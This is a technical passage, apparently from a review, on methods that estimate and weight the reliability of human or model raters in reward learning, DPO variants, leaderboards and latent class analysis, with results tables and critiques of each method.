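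TriTrust starts the reward at zero by setting the network's last layer to zero, so every clip begins with the same score and either clip in a pair is equally likely to be preferred. Every rater's coefficient starts at 1, so each choice has an equally large effect on the reward in the first step. If three reliable raters and one equally consistent adversary each compare the same number of pairs, their net effect equals that of two reliable raters. Spammers' effects cancel on average. Once the reward points in roughly the right direction, the raters' coefficients begin to separate, which reinforces that direction.

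If the reward instead starts from large random values, it ranks the clips before anyone has compared them. The coefficients then adapt to whichever raters agree with that arbitrary ranking.

Hosseini and colleagues tested both starting points without a robot. They generated 500 artificial clips of 50 steps each, computed true scores from a known formula, and simulated four raters who each judged 256 pairs. They counted a run as correct if the learned scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones. The table shows the share of correct runs out of 200:

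| Simulated raters | Large random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 spammer | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

The zero start follows the majority every time. The random start's 18% success rate is odd, because an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time. Some of these runs may have settled on neither direction, since any correlation below 0.5 counts as a failure, but the paper's explanation doesn't fully account for the result. The danger may be small in practice. When the initial score gaps were no larger than about 0.5, which is roughly what an ordinary network starts with, at least 92% of runs were correct for every mixture with a reliable majority. Problems began at gaps of about 1.4.

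These tests were also easier than real training in one respect. The learner used the same formula as the true reward and only had to find its 16 weights, whereas a real reward network also has to learn the form of the reward.

With ten raters, Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable raters, adversarial raters and spammers. The zero start was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, near chance when the numbers were equal, and wrong when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones. Spammers had little effect, although many of them could make the results less clear when the other two groups were nearly equal in number. A "majority" here therefore means more reliable raters than adversarial ones, even if reliable raters are less than half the crowd.

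The method reverses a rater's choices only if the rater is consistently wrong. The simulated adversary's coefficient settled near zero when it reversed its preferences at random half the time, and became slightly positive when it did so a quarter of the time.

### A reversed reward fits just as well

When three of four raters are adversarial, TriTrust gives the adversaries positive coefficients and the reliable rater a negative one, so it learns a reversed reward. This reward predicts the raters' choices exactly as well as the true reward would with the opposite coefficients, so testing the model on further choices by the same raters would not reveal the reversal. Collecting more of their comparisons wouldn't help either, because a larger sample would only show the adversarial majority's preferences more clearly. Training the policy to maximize the reversed reward more effectively would make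 its behavior worse.

A small amount of outside information can tell the correct reward from its reverse, as gold items do for labels. If the scores differ clearly, a few pairs judged by a trusted rater are usually enough. Hosseini and colleagues leave such checks for future work.

Pavel Czempin and colleagues published a related method in 2025 that does use trusted data. It also learns a neural reward together with a coefficient for each annotator, and the coefficient can depend on the situation being judged. The setting is simpler than a robot's because the data is already collected and decisions don't affect later states. In their main setting, Czempin and colleagues assume that no annotator is adversarial and don't allow negative coefficients, so the model can ignore a reversed annotator but can't learn from one. They save several versions of the model during training and choose among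 them by their performance on a trusted validation subset, where a reversed reward should do badly.

### From rewards to policies

To test whether better rewards lead to better robot behavior, Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust to PEBBLE, a standard preference-learning method that treats all raters alike. Three of the four simulated raters were reliable. The fourth was adversarial in one set of experiments and a spammer in the other. The comparison methods included plain PEBBLE and two variants, RIME and MCP, which are designed to limit the damage from wrong comparisons without using information about which rater made them.

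On Sweep-Into, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, one adversarial annotator in four was enough to keep plain PEBBLE's success rate close to zero. MCP's rate also stayed close to zero. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. On Cheetah-Run, which rewards a simulated animal for running fast, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best competitor at most 570. On a door-opening task, TriTrust kept a high success rate, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

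The gains were smaller when the fourth rater was a spammer. Every method learned to do Sweep-Into, where TriTrust started more slowly than RIME but later overtook it. On Cheetah-Run, TriTrust took the lead only in the second half of training. A spammer's random choices partly cancel out, so they harm equal weighting less than an adversary's choices do, as was also the case when ranking a fixed list.

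An adversary can be more useful than a spammer once the model has identified it. On Walker-Walk, a walking task, a crowd of two reliable raters and three spammers led to a score of 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one spammer with an adversary raised the score to 533. Across the four such replacements that Hosseini and colleagues could compare, the average gain was 98 points after 500 comparisons and 36 after 1,000, and it had disappeared by 3,000. One of the four replacements lowered the score when there were few comparisons, and each score is an average of only five runs.

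Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the adversarial tests are somewhat unfair to RIME and MCP, because neither was designed for a rater whose labels are consistently reversed. Their comparison of TriTrust with another rater model, the flip model, is more informative. They fitted the flip model to the same kind of reward network and tested it on Walker-Walk with two reliable raters, two spammers and one adversary. After 200,000 training steps, the policy trained with the flip model scored about 400, while TriTrust's scored more than 800. TriTrust's policy later leveled off near 950. The flip model's leveled off near 850 and fell to about 700 near the end of training.

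The scaled model scored higher in this experiment, but how one trains the model seems to matter more than which formula describes the raters. Without the extra weights that suppress near-spammers, TriTrust leveled off at around 550, well below the flip model. Those weights made a difference of 400 points, while the full versions of the two models differed by about 100. The simulated raters also behaved exactly as the scaled model assumes, which should have helped TriTrust.

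### Asking several raters about the same pair

TriTrust needs only one choice per pair. Two other designs pay for several and use the overlap to find unreliable raters.

Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, worked with existing recordings of Atari games, so their policy never generated new clips for comparison. They wanted to use cheap online workers whom researchers know only by an ID number. Their model, Deep Crowd-BT, starts from the flip model but replaces the rater's fixed probability q_j with a separate reliability for each choice.

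A small neural network estimates this reliability from the rater's identity, the identities and answers of other raters who judged the same pair, and the reward model's prediction for the pair. Agreement with a credible rater makes an answer more believable. If a rater calls two clips equally good, that answer is less believable when the reward model predicts that one is much better.

That last input helps when a pair has only a few labels, but it could also make the model overconfident. If the reward model wrongly puts x far above y and several raters prefer y, the reliability network can treat their answers as mistakes, so those answers do less to correct the reward model. Zhang and Kashima reduce this risk by first training the reward as if nearly all the answers were correct. They then alternate between updating the reward and the reliabilities.

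The simulation had 2,500 raters who judged at most 20 pairs each, with up to ten raters per pair. Raters could answer better, worse or equal, and they were right 70% of the time on average. Most had accuracies within about 14 percentage points of that average. Fewer than 1% were worse than guessing, so the simulation had almost no adversaries, unlike the TriTrust experiments.

Zhang and Kashima compared Deep Crowd-BT, which estimates rater reliability, with majority voting and a plain Bradley–Terry model. They trained policies on the resulting rewards with the same algorithm. Deep Crowd-BT led to higher final scores on Seaquest and Enduro, while its main benefit on Breakout and BeamRider was faster learning.

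*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) separates rater weighting from reward learning. Every rater judges every pair, a weighted vote combines their choices into one label per pair, and the reward model trains on these labels as if they came from a single person. This separation makes the method easy to add to existing systems.

The weights come from the raters' agreement rates. As with yes/no labels, the average product of two independent raters' choices (+1 for clip A, −1 for clip B) is θ₁θ₂, where θ is 2p − 1. Which clip is called A is arbitrary, so it seems reasonable to assume each rater is equally accurate for both answers.

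We can put these averages in a table with a row and a column for each rater. Away from the diagonal, row i contains θ_i times each other rater's θ, so all the rows follow the same pattern. The table's leading *eigenvector*, the single list of numbers that best reproduces this pattern, is roughly proportional to the θs and can serve as the voting weights. The diagonal breaks the pattern because everyone agrees completely with themselves, but this matters less in larger crowds. A rater who is right 90% of the time should get about four times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. Chhan and colleagues resolve the remaining sign ambiguity by assuming that most raters share the intended goal.

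In simulations of 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters, the weighted vote made fewer mistakes than the majority vote about 90% of the time. The improvement was usually between zero and four percentage points and tended to be larger when raters differed more in accuracy. The weighted vote also beat the best individual rater in nearly all crowds.

Chhan and colleagues then trained policies with two crowds of 15. They chose a first crowd in which weighting lowered the error rate by about four points. Policies trained on its weighted votes outperformed those trained on its majority votes on all three simulated tasks, and nearly matched policies trained on perfect answers on two of them. With the second crowd, the two voting methods were about equally accurate, and the policies differed much less.

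A gain of four points is near the top of the range Chhan and colleagues had found, so the first crowd's result is roughly the best one can expect rather than typical. The averages also leave out the two best and two worst of every ten runs, so the method may be less steady than it looks. The researchers think small gains in accuracy add up because a better reward in early rounds leads to better clips for later ones. This is plausible and fits the error rates they measured during training, but no experiment tests it separately.

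Fifteen labels for one pair could instead have been one label each for 15 pairs. Chhan and colleagues compared the weighted vote with other ways of using the same labels, but not with spreading the labels over more pairs. Their method couldn't use data spread this way because it requires every rater to answer every query, which they list as a limitation.

### Disagreement depends on what the robot can do

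The same weights can also identify raters whose goals differ from those of the majority. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people judging clips of a one-legged hopping robot. Eleven preferred clips of it moving forward quickly, and four preferred clips of it jumping high. After 25,000 training steps, the weights clearly separated the two groups, with the boundary at about zero.

After 100,000 steps, the separation was gone because the robot had learned to jump high and move fast at the same time. A clip that was good by one standard was usually good by the other, so the raters' different goals no longer led them to different choices.

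A larger test with 110 raters in the majority and 40 in the minority gave the same result. A clustering method that wasn't given the number of groups found two at 25,000 steps but only one at 100,000. At 25,000 steps, combining the choices within each group gave answers that were about 99% correct for the minority and 100% for the majority, judged by each group's own standard.

A rater's estimated weight therefore describes their choices on a particular set of clips. Someone who seems to agree with everyone may disagree later, when the policy produces behavior that separates the two goals again. An estimate made at 25,000 steps could be badly out of date at 100,000. TriTrust keeps one coefficient per rater throughout training, though the coefficient can adapt as new comparisons come in. TriTrust would probably give the four raters who like high jumps negative coefficients and count their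 choices in reverse, even though they have a different preference and aren't trying to sabotage training.

### The raters were programs

The TriTrust, Deep Crowd-BT and Crowd-PrefRL experiments all used simulated raters, so they don't show that rater weighting improves policies trained on human comparisons. Zhang and Kashima used simulation because they wanted precise control over error rates. Simulation also provides a known correct reward, which is needed to measure whether a method finds it.

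The simulated error rates seem realistic. Chhan and colleagues gave most of their raters error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found among people giving this kind of feedback. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three language-model projects. Disagreement overstates individual error because either person may be wrong. If both err independently and equally often, those figures correspond to error rates of about 13% to 24%.

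It is less clear whether the errors have a realistic pattern. In all three sets of experiments, each rater's errors came from a separate random draw, and no rater got tired or improved with practice. TriTrust's adversaries reversed the whole true reward, while a real person who misunderstands the task may reverse only one part of it, for example by preferring slow movements but still disliking falls. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) does let a rater's precision vary with the pair, to represent people who specialize. However, Hosseini and colleagues note that the methods it tested were given those precisions and didn't have to estimate them.

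The size of TriTrust's advantage also depends on how common adversarial raters are. Its largest gains came from crowds in which one in four raters consistently gave reversed labels. For a crowd of careful and careless raters, the spammer experiments and Crowd-PrefRL's modest gains are probably a better guide to how much weighting would help.

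## Does it work for language-model training data?

The robot experiments in the previous section used simulated raters. Language-model data allows a more realistic test, because some public datasets record which real person gave each label. Researchers can often check class labels, such as toxic or harmless, against reference answers, but preferences between two responses usually have no reference answers.

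### When every text has only one label

A company that pays for 10,000 labels can collect one label for each of 10,000 comments. Majority voting and Dawid–Skene are then of no use, because they rely on comparing different annotators' labels for the same comment. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model in place of a second annotator. Like Raykar's classifier, the model learns patterns from everyone's labels, and the method rates annotators by how well their labels fit those patterns.

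REALM takes its formula from ILEED, the model of robot demonstrators. Annotator j gives text i the label k with probability

$$P(y_{ij}=k)=\rho_j\,\pi_\theta(k\mid i)+\frac{1-\rho_j}{K}$$

Here ρ_j is the annotator's expertise, K is the number of classes and π_θ(k | i) is the probability that the language model assigns to class k. The prompt lists the classes as lettered options, and REALM uses only the model's probabilities for those letters, rescaled to sum to 1. As in ILEED, training fits the model and the expertise values together. If every ρ_j is 1, this is ordinary *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on labeled examples.

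Suppose there are three classes and an annotator's estimated expertise is currently 0.5. If the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 90%, there is a 73% chance that the label came from knowledge rather than a guess. If the model gives it 5%, the chance is 13%. The estimated expertise rises if the average of these chances over all the annotator's labels is above 0.5, and falls if it is below.

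This works only if the model learns general patterns before it memorizes individual labels. A model that had memorized a careless annotator's labels would predict them perfectly and assign that annotator a high expertise value. Ghiasvand and colleagues found that the expertise values have to change quickly early in training. On a set of medical questions with simulated annotators, accuracy was 37% when the values changed slowly and 52% when they changed a hundred times faster.

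### Results with real crowds

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with labels from real, identified annotators. The table shows the accuracy of a small language model with 250 million parameters. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning on the raw labels, and the last column shows what the model achieves when trained on the correct labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary, one label each | REALM, one label each | Ordinary, all labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM, all labels | Correct labels |
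|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| SentPolarity | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| GoEmotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

In WikiAttack, workers judged whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. With all the labels, Dawid–Skene followed by fine-tuning beat majority voting by 6.7 points, and REALM added another 1.9. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore comes from modeling the annotators, and a smaller part from doing so during training. With a single label per comment, REALM came within about a point of its result with all the labels.

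On WikiToxicity, fine-tuning on all the raw labels worked better than fine-tuning on either kind of aggregated label. This may be because aggregation gives each comment one label and discards how divided the annotators were. On GoEmotions, where trained raters of similar quality sorted comments by emotion, REALM made almost no difference, as one would expect.

These crowds, however, contained only the best and worst annotators. For WikiAttack, Ghiasvand and colleagues compared all 4,048 workers' labels with the reference answers and kept the 150 workers who agreed most and the 150 who agreed least. They built the other pools the same way. This removed the middling annotators who make up most of a real crowd, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in a typical project. The results do show that REALM can separate very good annotators from very bad ones without reference answers.

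All the models were versions of Flan-T5, with at most 780 million parameters. Ghiasvand and colleagues point out that a much larger model may already resist some of the noise. On the real data with one label per item, increasing the model size from 250 to 780 million parameters reduced REALM's gain from 7.7 to 3.5 points on WikiAttack and from 4.1 to 3.3 on WikiToxicity, but increased it from 2.8 to 3.9 on SentPolarity.

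### Annotators who are worse than random

Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated three annotators on five multiple-choice datasets, with one label per question. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, by 5.0 points on average.

In the hardest setting, one annotator is right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues call these two "near-random", but on two-choice questions they are adversarial, since guessing would be right half the time. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physics, about 63% of the training labels were therefore wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the largest model to choose wrong answers, and it scored 26.3%, compared with 76.5% when trained with REALM.

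PIQA also accounts for most of a trend that the paper emphasizes. In this setting, REALM's average gain rises with model size from 6.7 to 10.5 to 17.3 points, but without PIQA the gains are 8.0, 8.3 and 9.0 points.

The PIQA result is surprising because a model that reverses every answer would explain two of the three annotators, while the truth explains only one, so the reversed model should fit the labels better. REALM probably avoids the reversed solution because the language model already answers some questions correctly when training starts. This advantage is fragile, since the 250-million-parameter model scored 66% but at most 42% when the expertise values changed more slowly. With nine bad annotators and one good one, it scored 44%.

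Estimating expertise is also hardest with two classes. Ghiasvand and colleagues compare the estimates with each annotator's accuracy, but expertise and accuracy differ in REALM's formula. If the model always knows the answer, an annotator with expertise ρ choosing among K options is right with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, because some guesses are correct. On five-choice riddles, annotators with accuracies of 90% and 50% should therefore have expertise values of 0.875 and 0.375. REALM estimated 0.89 and 0.39, which is closer to the correct values than the paper's comparison suggests. On PIQA, which has two choices, the values should be 0.8 and 0, but the estimates were 0.30 and 0.01, so the method badly underestimated the good annotator.

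Seven of REALM's ten losses came on PubMedQA, a three-choice medical dataset, in tests where each annotator made one fixed kind of mistake. To produce a mistake, the simulation shifted the correct label by a fixed number of classes, which differed for each annotator. With three classes, a shift of three leads back to the correct class, so one annotator would never have been wrong. This may be why ordinary fine-tuning did so well in these tests.

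### Training on preferences directly

Many developers now train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) scores a response x by how much more probable training has made it:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here π_ref is the language model before this stage of training, and β is a constant. DPO fits these scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Like a standard reward model, it treats all raters alike.

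Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, put the same scores into the flip model, with a separate q_j for each rater, and fit it with a form of EM. Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The E-step computes the probability that the label is correct:

$$w=\frac{q_j\,\sigma(\Delta)}{q_j\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}$$

The M-step trains the language model with the loss

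$$-\,w\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and sets q_j to the average w of the rater's labels. Because training uses small batches, RE-PO in practice moves q_j only a tenth of the way toward the average in each batch. Every rater starts at 0.9.

If the two scores are equal, a label from a rater with q = 0.9 has w = 0.9. If the model gives the chosen response only a 5% chance of being the better one, w drops to 0.32. The label pushes the two scores apart with strength w − σ(Δ), which is 0.40 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. In ordinary DPO, the strengths would be 0.50 and 0.95, so a surprising label has much less influence in RE-PO.

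By Cao and colleagues' formula, a label pushes the model toward the opposite preference only if the rater's q is below 0.5. If q is above 0.5, w is larger than σ(Δ), so the label's effect can become very weak but never reverses. Cao and colleagues instead write that a label with a w near zero pushes the model toward the opposite preference.

In one example with a w of 0.037, the prompt asked for a single number that classifies a text. Both responses gave the right number, but the one marked as better went on to invent more exercises, some with wrong answers, so the low w seems justified. But if the model is wrong, the same calculation reduces the influence of the labels that would correct it. Zhang and Kashima's method also had this risk.

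Cao and colleagues prove that q converges to a rater's true reliability if the language model already predicts the true preferences perfectly. The proof doesn't cover the hard part of the problem, which is learning the preferences and the reliabilities together. They also simulated raters by adding known amounts of noise to AI-generated preference data, and the estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities.

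### Gains with and without rater identities

The data in RE-PO's main experiments doesn't record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one rater, with a single q. They measured results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges whether a system's answers to 805 instructions are better than those of a reference system. The scores below are win rates corrected for answer length, because the judge tends to favor long answers.

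On this benchmark, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama-3-8B, two open language models. Because q is the same for all raters, these gains come from giving less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability, not from telling good raters from bad ones. *Label smoothing*, a much simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method.

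The seven-point gain on Mistral also depends on the settings. With other starting values for q, the win rate was about 31%, and with other update speeds it ranged from 30.1% to 33.4%. All of these beat ordinary DPO, but Cao and colleagues used the best settings for their main result and compared the settings on the same benchmark.

MultiPref, a public dataset, does record real identities. It contains 10,461 pairs of responses judged by 227 people, some of them experts in the subject, with four judgments per pair. Cao and colleagues trained on it with a separate q for each rater. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used it to test another method, RGPO. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

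| Method | Language model | Ordinary DPO | With rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

RE-PO gained 3.0 and 4.4 points here, and the gains were similar when a different language model judged the answers. But Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with ordinary DPO on this dataset. Measuring how much the raters' identities contribute would also require testing a version with a single q for all 227 raters. The identities may not add much, since the gains were about as large on data without them.

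Most estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of lower values. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value of q from 0.80 to 0.99, the high estimates moved closer to 1 while the tail remained. The estimates therefore seem more useful for finding raters worth checking than for measuring how often each rater is wrong.

### Dawid–Skene first, training second

RGPO estimates the correct labels before it trains the language model. Each rater can prefer response A, prefer response B or call a tie, so Huang and colleagues run Dawid–Skene with three classes. A rater's confusion matrix can therefore represent tendencies such as avoiding a choice. They drop the pairs for which a tie is the most probable label and train on the rest with DPO.

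They also give each remaining pair a weight. A rater's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix. For each pair, RGPO adds up the reliabilities of the raters on each side, leaving out anyone who called a tie. If P is one side's share of the total, the weight is

$$\frac{1+\tanh s}{2},\qquad s=1+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

The quantity s is 1 when the raters are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. With equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one pair 0.59 and an evenly split pair 0.50, so an evenly split pair still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

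This weight varies little with a rater's reliability. The three rows of a spammer's confusion matrix are identical and each sums to 1, so the diagonal entries average exactly one third. The average MultiPref rater has a reliability of 0.65, so a spammer's vote counts about half as much. In the Dawid–Skene step, the spammer's vote would have no effect.

Huang and colleagues tested the two steps separately, using Llama-3-8B and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests:

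| Version | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the Dawid–Skene step, but this may not be because it identifies reliable raters. The step also classifies many more pairs as ties, 29% compared with 12% for equal votes, so RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Its training time was about 19% shorter, which Huang and colleagues present as an efficiency advantage, but that matches the share of pairs dropped. If the dropped pairs were too close to call, dropping close votes might give much of the benefit without any estimate of rater reliability.

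Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by removing judgments that the raters had marked as unsure or as guesses, then training with ordinary DPO. The resulting model scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, nearly as high as with the Dawid–Skene labels alone, and 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.3% for RGPO. But the filter removed just 4% of the individual judgments. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with those where the vote was closest.

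The gains also varied. With Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO lowered DPO's result on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1%. With SimPO, a training method that doesn't use a reference model, RGPO raised Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 73.1% to 80.1%. Changing one constant in the weight formula shifted Llama's result on AlpacaEval 2 between 36.1% and 39.1%, a range about as large as RGPO's gain over DPO.

Huang and colleagues' second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no rater identities, so they used each judgment's position in the data instead, as if one person had given all the first judgments, another all the second, and so on. The six positions differed in their typical scores, but this doesn't show that each position represents one person. For Llama trained with DPO, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.8% to 31.8%. The model had scored 30.3% before any preference training, so half of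 this gain only recovered what the model had lost under ordinary DPO.

Both benchmarks compare the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. A higher score means the answers are better by the benchmark's standard, which may differ from what the MultiPref raters wanted. A more direct test would check whether the trained model predicts the choices of raters whose judgments were not used in training.

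### Rating the voters on a leaderboard

People also use comparisons to rank finished language models. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two models and votes for the better one. Such leaderboards often use *Elo ratings*, which come from chess and use the Bradley–Terry formula. After each vote, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with larger changes for unexpected results. The order of the votes affects the ratings. If two equally rated models each beat the other once, the one that wins second ends up ahead.

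Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fit all the votes at once, so the order of the votes has no effect. They also give each voter a coefficient, which makes this the scaled model from the section on comparisons. To settle the sign ambiguity, they require the coefficients to add up to 1, which assumes that reliable voters outweigh adversarial ones. Without this constraint, two of five runs from random starting points produced one ranking, and the other three produced its reverse.

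The votes came from real people, but most had voted too few times to estimate their reliability. The dataset contains 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses, an average of two to three per address. Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes, about 13% of the data.

For these 42 voters, the coefficients improved predictions slightly. Given one vote that a model won and one that it lost, the method assigned the win a higher probability 75.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% without coefficients. The ranking of the 20 models changed little, mainly among models of similar strength.

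The improvement was larger when Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half the voters. Rankings then changed only about 30% as much as they did without coefficients, and a rule that flagged every voter with a negative coefficient identified the altered voters with an F1 score of around 90%. However, even the voters they call random had their votes changed to either a tie or a vote for the original loser, which makes them partly adversarial. Someone who really clicks at random would have a coefficient near zero and be much harder to catch with this rule.

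Some leaderboards use language models as voters. The same formula applies to them, but models that tend to vote for the same style of answer could all get high coefficients and move the ranking toward that style.

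## What happens when raters share errors or their reliability varies?

Suppose annotator A is still right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time, but C now copies every answer from B. A agrees with each of them on 58% of the items, as before, while B and C agree on 100%. With θ = 2p − 1, the three-annotator formula gives

$$\theta_A^2=\frac{0.16\times0.16}{1}=0.0256,\qquad \theta_B^2=\theta_C^2=\frac{0.16\times1}{0.16}=1$$

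The one-coin model therefore estimates A's accuracy at 58% and B's and C's at 100%. It uses B's answer for every item and is right 60% of the time, while A is right 90% of the time. Majority voting is also right 60% of the time, but it doesn't share the one-coin model's further error of assigning every label a probability of 100%.

Labeling more items makes the wrong estimates more precise but doesn't correct them, because the wrong accuracies fit the labels perfectly. If yes and no are equally common, a crowd in which B and C are always right and A is right 58% of the time produces every pattern of labels exactly as often as the real crowd does. With full confusion matrices, wrong estimates fit the labels perfectly however common each class is.

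Much less copying can also distort the estimates. If C copies B on one item in eight and answers independently otherwise, B and C agree on 58% of the items, as do the other two pairs, so the model estimates that all three raters are 70% accurate. If C copies more than that, the model ranks A last.

Adding a fourth annotator, D, who is independent and right 90% of the time, helps only a little. If we assume all four are independent, no set of accuracies now matches all six agreement rates, so we can tell that some annotators share errors, but not which ones. Perhaps B and C share errors, or perhaps B and C are always right and A and D share errors. Both explanations fit the labels exactly. In a model that assumes independence, treating B and C as perfect still fits better than the true accuracies do, by a factor of about 1.6 per item on average.

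If everyone makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to learn from. Suppose 5% of the photographs show geese that the whole crowd takes for ducks. The model labels them as ducks, and an annotator who got every photograph right would seem only 95% accurate.

### Medical tests without an answer key

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they evaluate several imperfect tests for a disease without a *gold standard*, meaning a test they can trust to be right. They fit the Dawid–Skene model, which they call a latent class model, with tests in place of annotators. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may share errors because they measure the same substance in the body or because they are all worse at detecting mild cases.

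Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out formulas for estimating the accuracy of three tests from the associations between their results. They concluded that these estimates "have no basis" when conditional independence fails and cautioned against using the method in practice.

One alternative is to model the dependence. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common ways to do this. Researchers can add a term for each pair of tests that tend to err together, or include a hidden trait for each patient, such as disease severity, that affects several tests at once.

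According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the estimated error rates depend on the kind of dependence one assumes between raters' errors, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which assumption is right. The example of A, B, C and D above has the same problem. In a follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd found that the choice of assumption hardly matters if even a small percentage of the patients also have a gold-standard result.

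The test results alone are not enough, as counting the unknowns shows. With three yes/no tests, even the model without dependence has seven unknowns, as many as there are free probabilities. With four tests, there are 15 free probabilities, but including a dependence term for each pair of tests in each class brings the number of unknowns to 21. With five tests, both numbers are 31, but even then a unique solution isn't guaranteed. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, attribute this shortage of information to adding dependence terms. Researchers can use fewer terms if they know which tests work in similar ways. But as Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, it isn't always clear whether tests share errors, or whether they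 do so in both sick and healthy people.

Known answers also help in the copying example. If A and B both label 20 gold items, A gets more right than B about 98% of the time.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models often label data, and researchers can measure how much they share errors on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, with up to ten choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture.

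*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on about 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. Any method that relies on agreement would treat such a question as easy.

A common way to summarize shared errors is the *effective number* of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

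In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that it would have reached 94% if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than majority voting, at 70.7%, and was within a percentage point of it on three other datasets.

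People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on these language tasks. However, the correct answer to each task is whichever one most of 100 people gave, so a mistake that most people make isn't counted.

Better models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two responses for 400 pairs with known answers:

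| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but together they count as fewer than one and a half independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate, so a higher effective number of judges doesn't always mean better labels. The formula describes how uncertain the judges' average error rate is and, as Hossain and colleagues point out, doesn't predict how often their majority will be right.

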